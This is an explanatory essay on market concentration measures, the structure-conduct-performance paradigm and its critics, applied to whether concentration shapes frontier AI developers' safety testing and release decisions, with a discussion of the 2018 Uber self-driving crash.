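# Market structure and safety in the AI industry: does concentration shape how developers behave?

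## What economists mean by market structure, and what structural risk is

Economists use "market structure" to mean the lasting features of a market that its firms must take into account: the number and size of sellers and buyers, the difficulty of entry, the differences between products, the structure of firms' costs, and the ownership links along the supply chain. Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies markets with few sellers, developed around the question of how much these features determine what firms do. In the 1950s many economists, most prominently Joe Bain, thought they determined much of it.

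A version of the question now arises for artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and there are few of them. Having only two, rather than twenty, could lead to more careful testing before release or less. Twenty rivals might push one another to release models sooner, but they would also give customers worried about safety more alternatives. Two might make enough money to pay for long tests but face too little competition to feel they need to run them.

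### Structure, conduct and performance

A town's gas stations illustrate what economists include in market structure. Suppose the town has six stations and many thousands of drivers, none of whom buys enough to bargain. Opening a seventh station requires a corner lot, a permit and underground tanks, and the owner would recover little of the money spent on tanks if the station closed. Economists call such unrecoverable spending a sunk cost. It can act as a barrier to entry, which is anything that lets established firms earn high profits without drawing in new competitors. The fuel is much the same everywhere, so stations differ mainly in location. Some may belong to the company that refines the fuel, which is an example of vertical integration, where one firm owns successive layers of the supply chain.

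Conduct is what the firms choose to do under those conditions. A station owner sets a price, decides whether to match a price cut across the road, and chooses how often to inspect the tanks. A market like this, with so few sellers that each has to consider how the others will respond, is an oligopoly. Performance is the result for society. Economists have mostly looked at prices, quality and innovation, but a study of safety also has to count harm, such as gasoline that seeps from an old tank into a neighbor's well.

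Competition authorities intervene in market structure to improve firms' conduct and the market's performance. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a guide to American merger law, describes a June 2025 settlement over a deal between the retailers Alimentation Couche-Tard and Giant Eagle. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) feared that the deal would end head-to-head competition in 35 local gasoline markets in Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania, so it had the companies sell 35 stations to another buyer. The FTC relied on competition from the new owner to restrain prices rather than setting them itself.

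For AI developers, the conduct that matters most here is safety conduct, meaning the choices that affect risk: how thoroughly a company tests a model, what safeguards it builds, whether it delays or restricts a release, what it discloses, and how much it spends on safety research. It is much less obvious whether an authority could improve this conduct by changing the number of developers, as the FTC hoped to do with gasoline prices.

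### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest firms, often the top four. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market have a combined share of 100 percent. Four firms with 25 percent each have the same combined share, even though a market with a clear leader may work quite differently from one without.

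The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, picks up the difference by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Four equal firms would give an index of 2,500. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so the leader in the example has 40 percent of sales but contributes more than half of the index. The scale runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. For an index of 3,000, that number is about 3.3.

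| Market | Share of largest firm | Share of four largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 50% | 100% | 5,000 |
| Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent | 40% | 100% | 3,000 |
| Five equal firms | 20% | 80% | 2,000 |
| Six equal firms | 17% | 67% | 1,667 |
| Twenty equal firms | 5% | 20% | 500 |

American authorities use the index to decide which mergers deserve suspicion. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2023, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The companies may try to rebut the presumption.

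When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*² in the sum, so the index rises by 2*ab*. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, well past the first threshold. The merger would fall just short of the second, because the new firm would hold exactly 30 percent.

These thresholds have changed over time. The 1982 guidelines set the line for high concentration at 1,800. The 2010 guidelines raised the trigger to an index above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the 2023 version returned to the older figures. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and The Global Legal Post still described them as the agencies' framework in July 2026. The agencies attributed the return to 1,800 to experience and evidence since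 2010, but studies of past mergers are too imprecise to favor one cutoff over the other. It seems best to treat the thresholds as conventions for deciding where to look. The Congressional Research Service considered it an open question whether courts would, like the agencies, give market structure independent weight.

An HHI also depends on how the analyst defines the market. A chain with a tiny share of the country's gasoline sales may own both stations in a small town, which is why the FTC counted 35 local markets in the Couche-Tard case. For AI, an analyst would have to choose between shares of chatbot users, business spending or something else, and the results could differ a good deal. The Department of Justice allows for a simple count of significant competitors where shares are hard to measure or a wide gap separates those competitors from the rest. For frontier developers, that count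 may often be more useful than an HHI.

The thresholds flag mergers that may harm competition, either by ending rivalry between the merging firms or by making it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate. They are not based on data about accidents or careless testing, so a market with an index of 3,000 is not necessarily more dangerous than one with an index of 1,500.

### Structural risk

Writers on AI risk use the word "structure" more broadly than economists do. The usage goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which objected to sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Misuse is when someone uses a system unethically, for example to make fake videos for political disruption, and an accident is when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both descriptions focus on the last step before the harm, and they suggest remedies aimed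 at that step, either punishing the culprit or building a more reliable system.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to trace causes further back, and they use the European railway system of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but they may have helped cause the war and widen it.

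One way to tell the perspectives apart is to ask what would happen if a single person or organization behaved differently. Misuse is a good description if taking a weapon away from one malicious user would remove most of the danger, and "accident" fits if a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm. Risk is structural to the extent that it would stay about the same after any one such change, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

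They see AI and the structure within which people act as affecting each other. AI can change that structure. If it helped one state find another's hidden nuclear forces, for example, both might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Monopoly is another of the possible effects, since AI may favor big companies if it increases returns to scale, meaning that output grows faster than inputs. Existing structures also affect decisions about AI. A military that expects its adversaries to field autonomous weapons may accept a risk of accidents that it would otherwise refuse. The effect of concentration on developers' safety conduct is also of this second kind.

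*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate list of risks, so an accident can also have structural causes. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a given incentive contributed to a given harm and how much changing that incentive would help.

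### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure affecting decisions about AI is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected Herzberg in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. The engineers feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

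Much of this matches a 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The unit was well behind its rivals, and its leaders were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive. In November 2017 a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because sudden maneuvers in response to false alarms could endanger other drivers, and the human operator was there to deal with real threats. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

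Federal investigators published their findings nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, and those findings complicate the story. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other," and discarded her earlier movements each time it switched. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had designed it to do so to guard against false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's original Volvo braking system to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

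The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture." It also listed Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing as a contributing factor.

So the engineers had technical reasons for their choices, and the evidence that they acted out of fear of competitors is weaker than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. Competition could still have influenced them, since a team under less pressure might have kept an immature system off public roads until it could brake safely by itself.

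Market structure alone doesn't easily explain the crash, because companies developing self-driving cars made different decisions about staffing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two. A different decision by Uber alone might well have saved Herzberg's life, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. The structural claim therefore has to be about the general level of risk, meaning that firms under this sort of pressure will sooner or later compromise safety in some way, even if nobody can say which firm or how. A single crash is not enough evidence to confirm or reject that claim.

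The case also shows that "structure" in this sense covers much more than market structure. Uber's lag behind its rivals was a market condition. But the bonuses for hitting milestones, which Business Insider also described, and the staff's fear for their jobs came from inside the company, and Arizona's light rules came from government. Data on the number and size of the firms developing self-driving cars would not have shown most of these factors.

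### When concentration is a structural risk

Herzberg was a pedestrian, though *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls her a passenger. The difference matters to an economist because a passenger is a customer, who can refuse to ride with a company that has a bad record, while Herzberg had no dealings with Uber. Her death was an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Lawsuits and public anger make the company bear part of such a cost, but seldom all of it.

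The pursuit of profit may produce too little safety because of externalities. Imagine that an extra month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and prevent, on average, $100 million of harm, of which only $10 million would fall on the developer. Society would gain a net $80 million from the test, but a developer that considered only its own profit would skip it because running it would lose the company $10 million.

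A monopolist and one firm among twenty would both skip the test if they faced these figures. Concentration matters if it changes the figures. A month's delay may cost a firm more when a close rival is ready to take its customers, and a scandal may cost a dominant firm more because it has more business to lose. A firm that cares about outsiders will also count some of their losses, but it may still release early if it expects a less careful rival to release a similar model anyway. Concentration is therefore a structural risk if it changes what well-meaning firms do in ways like these.

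Market structure can also be a source of structural risk without changing how developers behave, if it makes the resulting harm worse. When most hospitals and banks rely on one company's model, a single undetected flaw can reach all of them at once, however carefully the company tested. With twenty suppliers, the same flaw might affect only one supplier's customers, although twenty companies could each make a mistake. The number of firms also affects the one-actor test. If a single company built every frontier model, it could remove much of the danger by becoming more cautious, whereas one cautious firm among twenty might make hardly any difference to the total.

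## How the structure-conduct-performance paradigm worked

The structure-conduct-performance paradigm holds that technology and demand shape a market's structure, the structure shapes how firms behave, and their behavior determines how well the market serves its customers. *Structure–Conduct–Performance* (Perloff, Karp and Golan, 2010) calls technology and demand the "basic conditions" of an industry. Economists at Harvard began developing the paradigm in the 1930s. According to *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of the Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm* (Panhans, 2023), it was the core framework of industrial organization for two decades and most influenced American competition policy from the 1950s through the 1970s.

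The town with six gas stations illustrates each link. The market's structure is a handful of stations, because the cost of land and tanks and the town's limited demand for fuel leave no room for more. Each owner can see the others' prices and knows they would match a cut within hours. A cut would win few customers and cost every station money, so the owners' conduct is to leave prices alone. The market's performance is worse for drivers, who pay more than they would in a town with thirty stations. Any link can fail. For example, two owners who dislike each other may start a price war, in which case the same structure produces different conduct.

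### Chamberlin, Mason and Bain

Edward Chamberlin supplied much of the theory. Economists already had good models of markets with countless sellers and of markets with one, but most real industries fall somewhere between. Chamberlin's 1933 book covered these intermediate cases, including markets where each firm sells a slightly different product. It also contained the argument about matched price cuts. Chamberlin thought that an industry would stay competitive until its leading firms controlled some critical share of output, and that prices would then rise to roughly the monopoly level, even if the firms never discussed them.

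Edward Mason, Chamberlin's colleague at Harvard, wanted to study firms in their actual markets and produce results that policymakers could use. He treated market structure as an influence on market outcomes, and he and his colleagues at first studied one industry at a time.

Joe Bain studied under Mason and Chamberlin and turned their ideas into propositions that could be tested with data from many industries at once. His 1959 textbook, *Industrial Organization*, contained no mathematical models. It classified markets by seller concentration, buyer concentration, product differentiation, and ease of entry. When the American Economic Association honored Bain in 1982, its citation (reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist) called Mason and Chamberlin the field's "two grandparents" and Bain its father.

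### Bain's tests

Bain (1951), in *Relation of Profit Rate to Industry Concentration*, compared American manufacturing industries from 1936 to 1940. Pautler (1982), in *A Review of the Economic Basis for Broad-Based Horizontal Merger Policy*, describes the design. For each of 42 industries, Bain averaged the leading firms' after-tax profits as a percentage of shareholders' equity. He then split the industries into two groups by whether the eight largest firms held at least 70 percent of the market.

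Profits averaged 11.8 percent in the more concentrated group and 7.5 percent in the less concentrated group. But within each group, Bain found no clear relation between concentration and profit. An industry where eight firms held 95 percent of the market did not reliably earn more than one where eight firms held 75 percent. Consistent with Chamberlin's idea of a critical level, Bain concluded that there were two kinds of oligopoly, one concentrated enough for firms to price much as a monopolist would and one where pricing stayed close to competitive.

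Bain's threshold was low by modern merger standards. If eight equally sized firms hold 70 percent of a market and many tiny firms hold the rest, the HHI is a little above 600, about a third of today's threshold for high concentration.

Bain's second study, published in 1956 in *Barriers to New Competition*, looked at barriers to entry. It covered 20 industries in two periods, 1936 to 1940 and 1947 to 1951, and Bain used his own judgment to class their barriers as very high, substantial, or moderate to low. Industries with very high barriers earned distinctly more than those with substantial barriers, while the gap between the lower two classes was smaller. To separate the effect of barriers from that of concentration, Bain compared highly concentrated industries with one another. Those with very high barriers were again clearly more profitable, though he didn't test whether chance could explain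 the difference. The most profitable industries, including cars, liquor, cigarettes and typewriters, also sold strongly differentiated products, and Bain suspected that brand loyalty helped keep newcomers out.

Bain presented these results as tentative, with good reason. Gort and Singamsetti, in *Concentration and Profit Rates*, point out that the business cycle strongly affected the years 1936 to 1940, so the gap in profits may partly reflect differences in how industries respond to booms and slumps. The samples were also small. Pautler notes that for at least 15 years, others mostly did not repeat Bain's qualifications.

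Later studies mostly found an effect in the same direction as Bain's. Michael Mann found a similar pattern in 30 industries during the 1950s. George Stigler, using a larger sample than Bain's, found no significant relation for 1938 to 1950 but found one for the early and mid-1950s. According to Pautler, most economists by 1968 accepted that concentration and profits were correlated and that monopoly power was the reason.

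The critical level held up less well. Kwoka (1977) reports in *The Effect of Market Shares and Share Distribution on Industry Performance* that many researchers could not find a jump at 70 percent, and that nearly all got a closer fit by counting four firms rather than eight. Even then, in data for 1967, the share of the four largest firms alone explained only about 12 percent of the variation in industries' price-cost margins. Kwoka's own study of 314 industries in 1972 suggested that the size of the top two firms mattered most. Margins were higher where both were large. A large third firm seemed, if anything, to lower them, although the evidence for this was weak.

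### From profits to prices

Profit was difficult to use as a measure because accounting profit differs from economic profit, and because industries as unlike as steel and cigarettes differ in many ways besides concentration. Leonard Weiss, who had led much of the statistical work that followed Bain's, came to prefer prices. In a 1989 book, he and his colleagues compared the price of the same item, such as Portland cement, across markets that differed in place, time or type of transaction. They concluded that concentration tends to raise prices, and many economists considered this evidence much better than the older work on profits.

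Newmark (2004) disagreed in *Price-Concentration Studies*, a paper for a workshop held by the American antitrust agencies. If one grocery chain in a city offers better service, charges more for it and still wins customers, the city's grocery market will have both higher prices and higher concentration, although nobody is worse off. Weiss had anticipated this objection, arguing that a high price might be a sign of quality in wine but surely not in cement. Newmark replied that sellers nearly always compete on something besides price, and that even where they compete only on price, differences in the size of local markets could produce the same pattern.

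Weiss's method is still more convincing than Bain's, because it removes most of the differences between industries that made Bain's comparisons hard to interpret. It works best for a standard product sold in many separate places. Frontier AI models are nearly the opposite, because developers sell them across much of the world and buyers care a lot about differences in quality.

### Conduct, the link that Bain could not observe

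Neither the profit studies nor the price studies measured conduct. Bain discussed it at length in his textbook, where it included collusion and tactics for driving out rivals, but firms do not report such things to the census. He acknowledged that his comparisons left conduct "substantially unascertained." They related structure to performance, and he inferred conduct from theory. If concentrated industries earned more, their firms were presumably holding back from competing on price.

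Bain had to rely on histories of single industries, including light bulbs, oil, cigarettes and steel, for direct evidence. As Panhans summarizes them, these cases suggested that firms in very concentrated industries tended to act in step without any agreement, and that collusion, where it occurred, was usually imperfect. Entry barriers did not seem to have much systematic effect on conduct. This is awkward for the paradigm, because barriers were one of the two features Bain had tied most firmly to profits. Either barriers raised profits mostly through something other than conduct, or the case histories were too few and too rough to reveal their effect on it.

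Relating structure directly to performance, without observing what firms did, was tolerable for Bain's question. He could learn something this way because he had a definite prediction from theory, that fewer sellers would mean higher prices, and profit figures for dozens of industries.

Bain also thought that causes could run in both directions, and he called structure, conduct and performance an "interrelated complex of phenomena." Frederic Scherer's 1970 textbook, which drew heavily on Bain, opened with a diagram in which arrows led from structure to conduct to performance and other arrows led back. In Bain's own theory of limit pricing, for example, established firms may keep prices low enough to make entry unattractive, so their conduct helps determine how many competitors they have.

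Efficiency can change structure too. Bain described the spread of supermarket chains, which could charge 10 to 15 percent less than independent grocers and still make a profit. Some of their advantage came from squeezing suppliers, but he judged that most of it came from real savings and that the change was good on balance. He even favored repealing the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law that limited the discounts large buyers could get, because he thought it weakened price competition.

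### Policy without proof of misconduct

If structure largely determines conduct, a government can improve conduct by controlling structure. The U.S. Department of Justice adopted this reasoning in its *1968 Merger Guidelines*, focusing on market structure chiefly because firms' conduct "tends to be controlled by the structure of that market." The Department also expected that using a few structural measures would make its decisions easier to reach and easier for companies to predict. Donald Turner, who ran its Antitrust Division from 1965 to 1968, had a law degree and a doctorate in economics from Harvard, and had belonged to the group of Harvard lawyers and economists that developed Mason's ideas.

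The thresholds were strict. If the four largest firms held about 75 percent or more of a market, the Department would ordinarily challenge a company with a 15 percent share for buying one with 1 percent, or a merger between two companies with 4 percent each. Those mergers raise the HHI by 30 and 32 points, whereas the threshold in the present guidelines is a rise of more than 100. Except in unusual cases, the Department would not accept greater efficiency as a defense.

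It did make an exception for industries that new technology was creating or transforming, because their market boundaries and structure might be "of uncertain significance." Mason had gone further in 1957, writing that where innovation is rapid, market share is "essentially irrelevant to a judgement of market power." Even economists who believed in the paradigm might have hesitated to apply it to frontier AI, an obvious candidate for this exception.

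Merger rules can stop markets from becoming more concentrated, but they do nothing about firms that are already dominant. Bain objected that the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopoly, punished conduct. The government had to show that a monopolist had excluded competitors, however badly the market performed, and doing so took years and often failed. Bain wanted the law to treat monopolistic structures as generally illegal, with breakup as the normal remedy. Carl Kaysen and Turner made a similar case in *Antitrust Policy* (1959), which had a preface by Mason, and proposed a new agency with the power to break up firms that had "unreasonable market power."

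Twenty years later, Weiss (1979) still argued for a version of this in *Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm and Antitrust*. A firm that had long held perhaps half or more of a market, with no close rival, could be broken up even without proof that it had behaved badly. It could defend itself by showing that its position came from economies of scale or valid patents.

In July 1968 a White House task force recommended a law to break up concentrated industries. The goal was to reduce the four largest firms' combined market share to below 50 percent, with no more than 12 percent for any one of them. Robert Bork, a task force member, dissented, arguing that a correlation between concentration and profit would prove nothing even if it existed. *Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (1974) supported another plan, then before Congress, to create a Federal Industrial Reorganization Commission.

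None of these proposals became law. They would have had courts or officials judge performance directly from structure, as Bain's research had done. The government still had to allege misconduct, as it did when it sued the computer maker IBM in 1969. Weiss testified that IBM was dominant, highly profitable and protected by high barriers. IBM's main economist, Franklin Fisher, used the same framework to reach the opposite conclusion, treating the profits as a reward for innovation and risk. The Department dropped the case in 1982. By then economists at Chicago had attacked the evidence behind the paradigm, and game theory was replacing the paradigm as the foundation of the field.

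### What the paradigm would predict for safety

Bain's work offers no guidance on safety, because he considered only material results such as prices, profits and efficiency. He set aside even the old worry that big business threatens democracy. Any prediction about how concentration affects AI developers' safety conduct therefore borrows the paradigm's form but relies on links that its economists never tested.

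There are at least four plausible routes.

| What greater concentration may change | How a developer might respond | Effect on safety conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer rivals are ready to take customers during a delay | Hurry less and test for longer | Safer |
| Profits are higher and more secure | Spend more on safeguards and safety research | Safer |
| Buyers have fewer alternatives | Make less effort to satisfy buyers who want safety | Less safe |
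| Fewer firms are needed for an agreement | Agree with rivals, openly or tacitly, on how to behave | Either, depending on what they agree |

The first and third routes can work against each other within a single decision. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing costs the developer $20 million and prevents $10 million of its own losses. Suppose that $15 million of the cost is sales lost to a close rival during the delay. If the rival disappears, those customers wait, so the test costs only $5 million and would be worth running if its benefit stayed at $10 million. But suppose also that $6 million of that benefit is business that would have gone to the rival after an accident. Those customers now have nowhere else to go, so the benefit drops to $4 million and the developer still skips the test, though slightly different figures would lead it to run the test.

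Secure profits give only limited reason to expect safer behavior. Bain's results, if sound, show that firms in concentrated and protected markets earn higher profits, but not how they spend them. Higher profits don't make an unprofitable safety test profitable, so they matter mainly where managers care about safety for its own sake or where a company would otherwise struggle to pay for safety work that is in its own interest.

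Chamberlin's reasoning about prices applies fairly directly to AI developers. A developer may hold back an unfinished model because it expects rivals to respond to an early release by releasing early too. It may also keep embarrassing test results private because it expects the others to do the same. Having fewer firms would make both kinds of restraint easier to sustain, but only holding back unfinished models would improve safety.

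Bain's work on barriers to entry suggests that both of the routes marked "safer" would be weak if a newcomer could catch up with the leaders within a year. Even in a market with only two developers, the leaders might then have neither comfortable profits nor much less pressure to hurry.

Bain's work on concentration is less useful here. He measured the share held by the eight largest firms, which is 100 percent in any market with eight or fewer developers. A market with two developers and a market with five therefore both fall at the top of his scale, where he found no difference in profits. Kwoka's finding about the top two firms is more relevant, but it concerns margins rather than safety.

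Bain's shortcut is also much riskier here than it was for prices. He could compare 42 industries, but there is only one frontier AI industry, and no data on the harm it causes are comparable to his profit rates. Even with such data, the results would be hard to interpret, because concentration can affect safety in opposite directions. If concentrated markets had as many accidents as competitive ones, concentration might have no effect on safety, or it might have two large effects that cancel. To tell which, a researcher would have to observe developers' conduct: how long they test, when they release, what safeguards they build and what they disclose.

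## Why economists stopped inferring conduct from structure

Bain saw high profits in concentrated industries and concluded that firms in them were holding back from competing. By the late 1980s, few specialists still reasoned this way. Some thought Bain had cause and effect backwards. Others distrusted the profit figures, or believed that potential entrants could restrain even a monopolist. Game theorists showed that firms in identical markets could behave quite differently.

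### Efficiency as a cause of concentration

The economist Harold Demsetz once heard of a claim, made at a University of Chicago club, that General Motors was the only carmaker making money. *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, recounts the story. General Motors was by far the largest American car company. If concentration had let carmakers keep prices high, its smaller rivals should have made money too.

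Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, offered another explanation for why concentration and profits rise together. Some firms find a cheaper way to produce, or a better product. They win customers from their rivals, which makes the market more concentrated, and they earn high profits because their costs are low. This happens even though the firms are all still competing.

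Suppose six firms sell the same product, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell per day. Each unit costs $30 to make, and each firm decides alone how much to make. Selling one more unit earns a firm its margin (price minus cost) but lowers the price by $1 on all the units it already sells. So each firm increases its output until its margin in dollars equals the number of units it sells per day. Each firm ends up selling 10 units a day at a price of $40.

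Now two of them discover a process that costs only $16 a unit, and the other four cannot copy it.

| | All six firms at $30 | Two firms at $16, four at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $36 |
| Daily sales of each low-cost firm | none exist | 20 units |
| Daily sales of each $30 firm | 10 units | 6 units |
| HHI | 1,667 | 2,305 |
| Profit of each low-cost firm | none exist | $400 |
| Profit of each $30 firm | $100 | $36 |
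| Profit of the whole industry | $600 | $944 |

Concentration has risen past the current US threshold of 1,800 and the industry's profit has risen by more than half, but customers pay $4 less than before and the firms are not colluding. A researcher using Bain's method would still count this market as evidence for Bain's view.

Schmalensee (1987), in *Intra-Industry Profitability Differences in U.S. Manufacturing*, put the argument into a formula. Let a firm's rate of return be *a* + *bs*, where *s* is its market share, *a* is what a very small firm in that industry would earn, and *b* measures how much the return rises with share. Averaging over all the firms, weighted by share, gives

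industry return = *a* + *bH*

where *H* is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. If *b* is positive, more concentrated industries will earn more even if *a* is the same everywhere, and that was roughly Demsetz's position. Bain's position was roughly that *a* is higher in concentrated industries, because collusion there helps everyone. Both predict the same correlation between concentration and average profit, but they disagree about small firms.

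Demsetz tested this using 1963 data on 95 groups of industries. He found that small firms tended to be less profitable than large ones, and that the gap did not narrow as concentration rose. If there had been effective collusion, Pautler explains, small firms should have shared in the gains. A later study by Carter, covering more than 600 industries, found that concentration went with higher margins for the four largest firms but not clearly for the next four.

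This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. A dominant firm that charges a high price may keep inefficient small firms in business, which would produce figures much like Demsetz's. Bond and Greenberg found that the link between concentration and profit in his data was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for advertising, which might be a barrier to entry. Demsetz's argument also led to a long series of studies on how much of a firm's profit depends on its industry and how much on the firm itself.

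Yale Brozen, at Chicago, attacked Bain's results more directly, arguing that Bain had measured industries when they were out of equilibrium. The high profits in Bain's concentrated industries later tended to fall, and the low profits elsewhere tended to rise. With a larger sample of 89 industries, Brozen found no relation between concentration and profit in 1939 and 1940. He also objected that Bain had used only the leading firms' profits, which would overstate an industry's profitability if its leaders were its most efficient firms. Pautler notes that two years of data could be just as unrepresentative as Bain's five, and that later research with better data cast doubt on Brozen's claim that the relation would vanish in large samples.

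The best reply to Demsetz came from prices. In the example, concentration rises because two firms cut their costs, and the price falls. If most concentration arose this way, concentrated markets should usually be cheaper, but studies from the 1960s and 1970s mostly found the opposite:

- Donald Hester estimated that a monopoly bank would charge 27 percent more interest than banks in a nearly competitive market, and lend 74 percent less to the same customer.
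- Reuben Kessel found that when more underwriters bid for a tax-exempt bond, they kept a smaller gap between the price they paid for it and the price at which they resold it. The effect faded after seven to ten bids.
- Howard Marvel found higher gasoline prices in more concentrated cities, using data from 22 cities between 1964 and 1971.
- Lamm found that food prices in 18 metropolitan areas were higher where the three leading grocery chains had larger shares, and lower where the fourth chain did.

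There were exceptions. Landon found that greater concentration tended to raise newspapers' advertising rates, but that larger circulation reduced them enough for a merger of two papers to lower rates overall. Chicago economists had always accepted that governments could create monopolies, so they could explain the results for banking and bond underwriting, where governments restricted entry. The gasoline and grocery results are harder for them to dismiss.

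Sam Peltzman tried to measure both effects at once, in 165 industries between 1947 and 1967. He found that unit costs fell most where concentration was rising. Firms kept some of the savings, so their profits rose, but prices still fell. Frederic Scherer examined the histories of many of these industries and disputed the explanation. He thought new products had often made firms grow quickly, and that this growth had then lowered their costs.

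Demsetz and Weiss eventually debated the matter at Columbia Law School. By Scherer's account, which Panhans cites, Weiss conceded several points and proposed further tests, which gave some support to a modified version of the paradigm. That conclusion seems fair for prices. But a high average profit in a concentrated industry could no longer count as evidence that its firms were holding back from competing, because efficiency could explain it equally well.

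### Accounting profits and the IBM trial

In the IBM trial, which began in 1975, the economists disagreed about how to apply Bain's framework to the market for general-purpose computer systems. Weiss saw high barriers to entry. Fisher, testifying for IBM, adjusted Bain's own measure of those barriers for inflation and concluded that a newcomer did not need very much capital.

Fisher also quoted Mason's warning against relying on market share where innovation is rapid. A computer maker might hold most of the market because it built the best machine last year, then lose it when a rival builds a better one. Fisher therefore wanted to know how IBM had won its share and how it kept it. Economists could not use Bain's framework to tell whether IBM's profits came from monopoly or from past innovation.

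Fisher did attack one part of the paradigm outright, the studies that related profits to concentration. Panhans gives two of his reasons. The first is that competition drives profits to zero only in the long run, so a profitable industry may be competitive but not yet in long-run equilibrium. The second is that accounting profit isn't the same as economic profit, which is what remains after all costs, including a normal return on the money invested.

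The second problem is worst for companies that do a lot of research. If a company spends $100 million on research this year and collects $110 million from the results next year, its true return on the research is 10 percent. But accountants normally count research as a cost in the year the company pays for it, so the books show a $100 million loss this year and a $110 million profit next year. If the company's only recorded asset is $200 million of equipment, its reported return in the second year is 55 percent. A researcher who looked only at that year might suspect a monopoly.

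Schmalensee shows that the choice of measure can determine whether profitability appears to rise or fall. He calculated twelve accounting measures of average profitability in American manufacturing for 1953 to 1983. Seven fell and five rose.

His results also offer the best reply to Fisher. All twelve measures showed that the profit advantage of large firms over small ones had shrunk substantially. A pattern that appears on every measure is more likely to be real, so accounting data may still be useful for some comparisons.

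Another response was to avoid accounting profits. Lindenberg and Ross, whose work Pautler reviews, divided the market value of each of 246 large firms by the cost of replacing its assets. A ratio well above one suggests that a firm earns more than a normal return. They found a positive relation between this ratio and concentration, but it wasn't statistically significant. The ratio doesn't separate monopoly from efficiency either, since investors will pay extra for both.

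Fisher's objection applies strongly to frontier AI developers. A developer that spends heavily on research can report large losses whether or not it has much power over prices, so its accounts would be a poor guide to whether it can afford to delay a release.

### Competitors who have not entered yet

Chicago economists also thought that Bain had exaggerated barriers to entry. They argued that if firms were earning unusually high profits, others would enter and compete those profits away. Richard Posner gave the example of a plant that costs $10 million and lasts ten years. The traditional view treated the $10 million as a hurdle for newcomers. Posner replied that the plant costs $1 million a year, and that established firms bear the same cost if they plan to replace their own plants.

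William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig took this reasoning furthest in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). They call a market perfectly contestable if an outsider can enter it with the same costs as the firms already there and leave without losing money. In such a market, even a single seller has to charge a price that just covers its costs. If it charged more, an outsider could undercut it slightly, collect the profit and leave before the seller could respond. An economist therefore could not infer the price in such a market from the number of sellers.

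After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, economists mostly found that fares were higher on routes with fewer carriers. The threat of entry evidently did less to hold down fares than actual competitors did, even though an airline can quickly move its planes to a different route.

Sunk costs are the main weakness in the argument. Suppose Posner's plant earns its owner $3 million a year after wages, materials and other running costs. An outsider that could build an identical plant for $10 million and resell it after a year for $9 million would make $2 million. But if nobody would buy the plant, the outsider would need more than three years at current prices to recover its $10 million. If it entered, those prices would be unlikely to last that long, because the established firm has already paid for its own plant and would rather cut its price almost to running costs than close.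 An outsider that expects this will stay out, and the high price can last.

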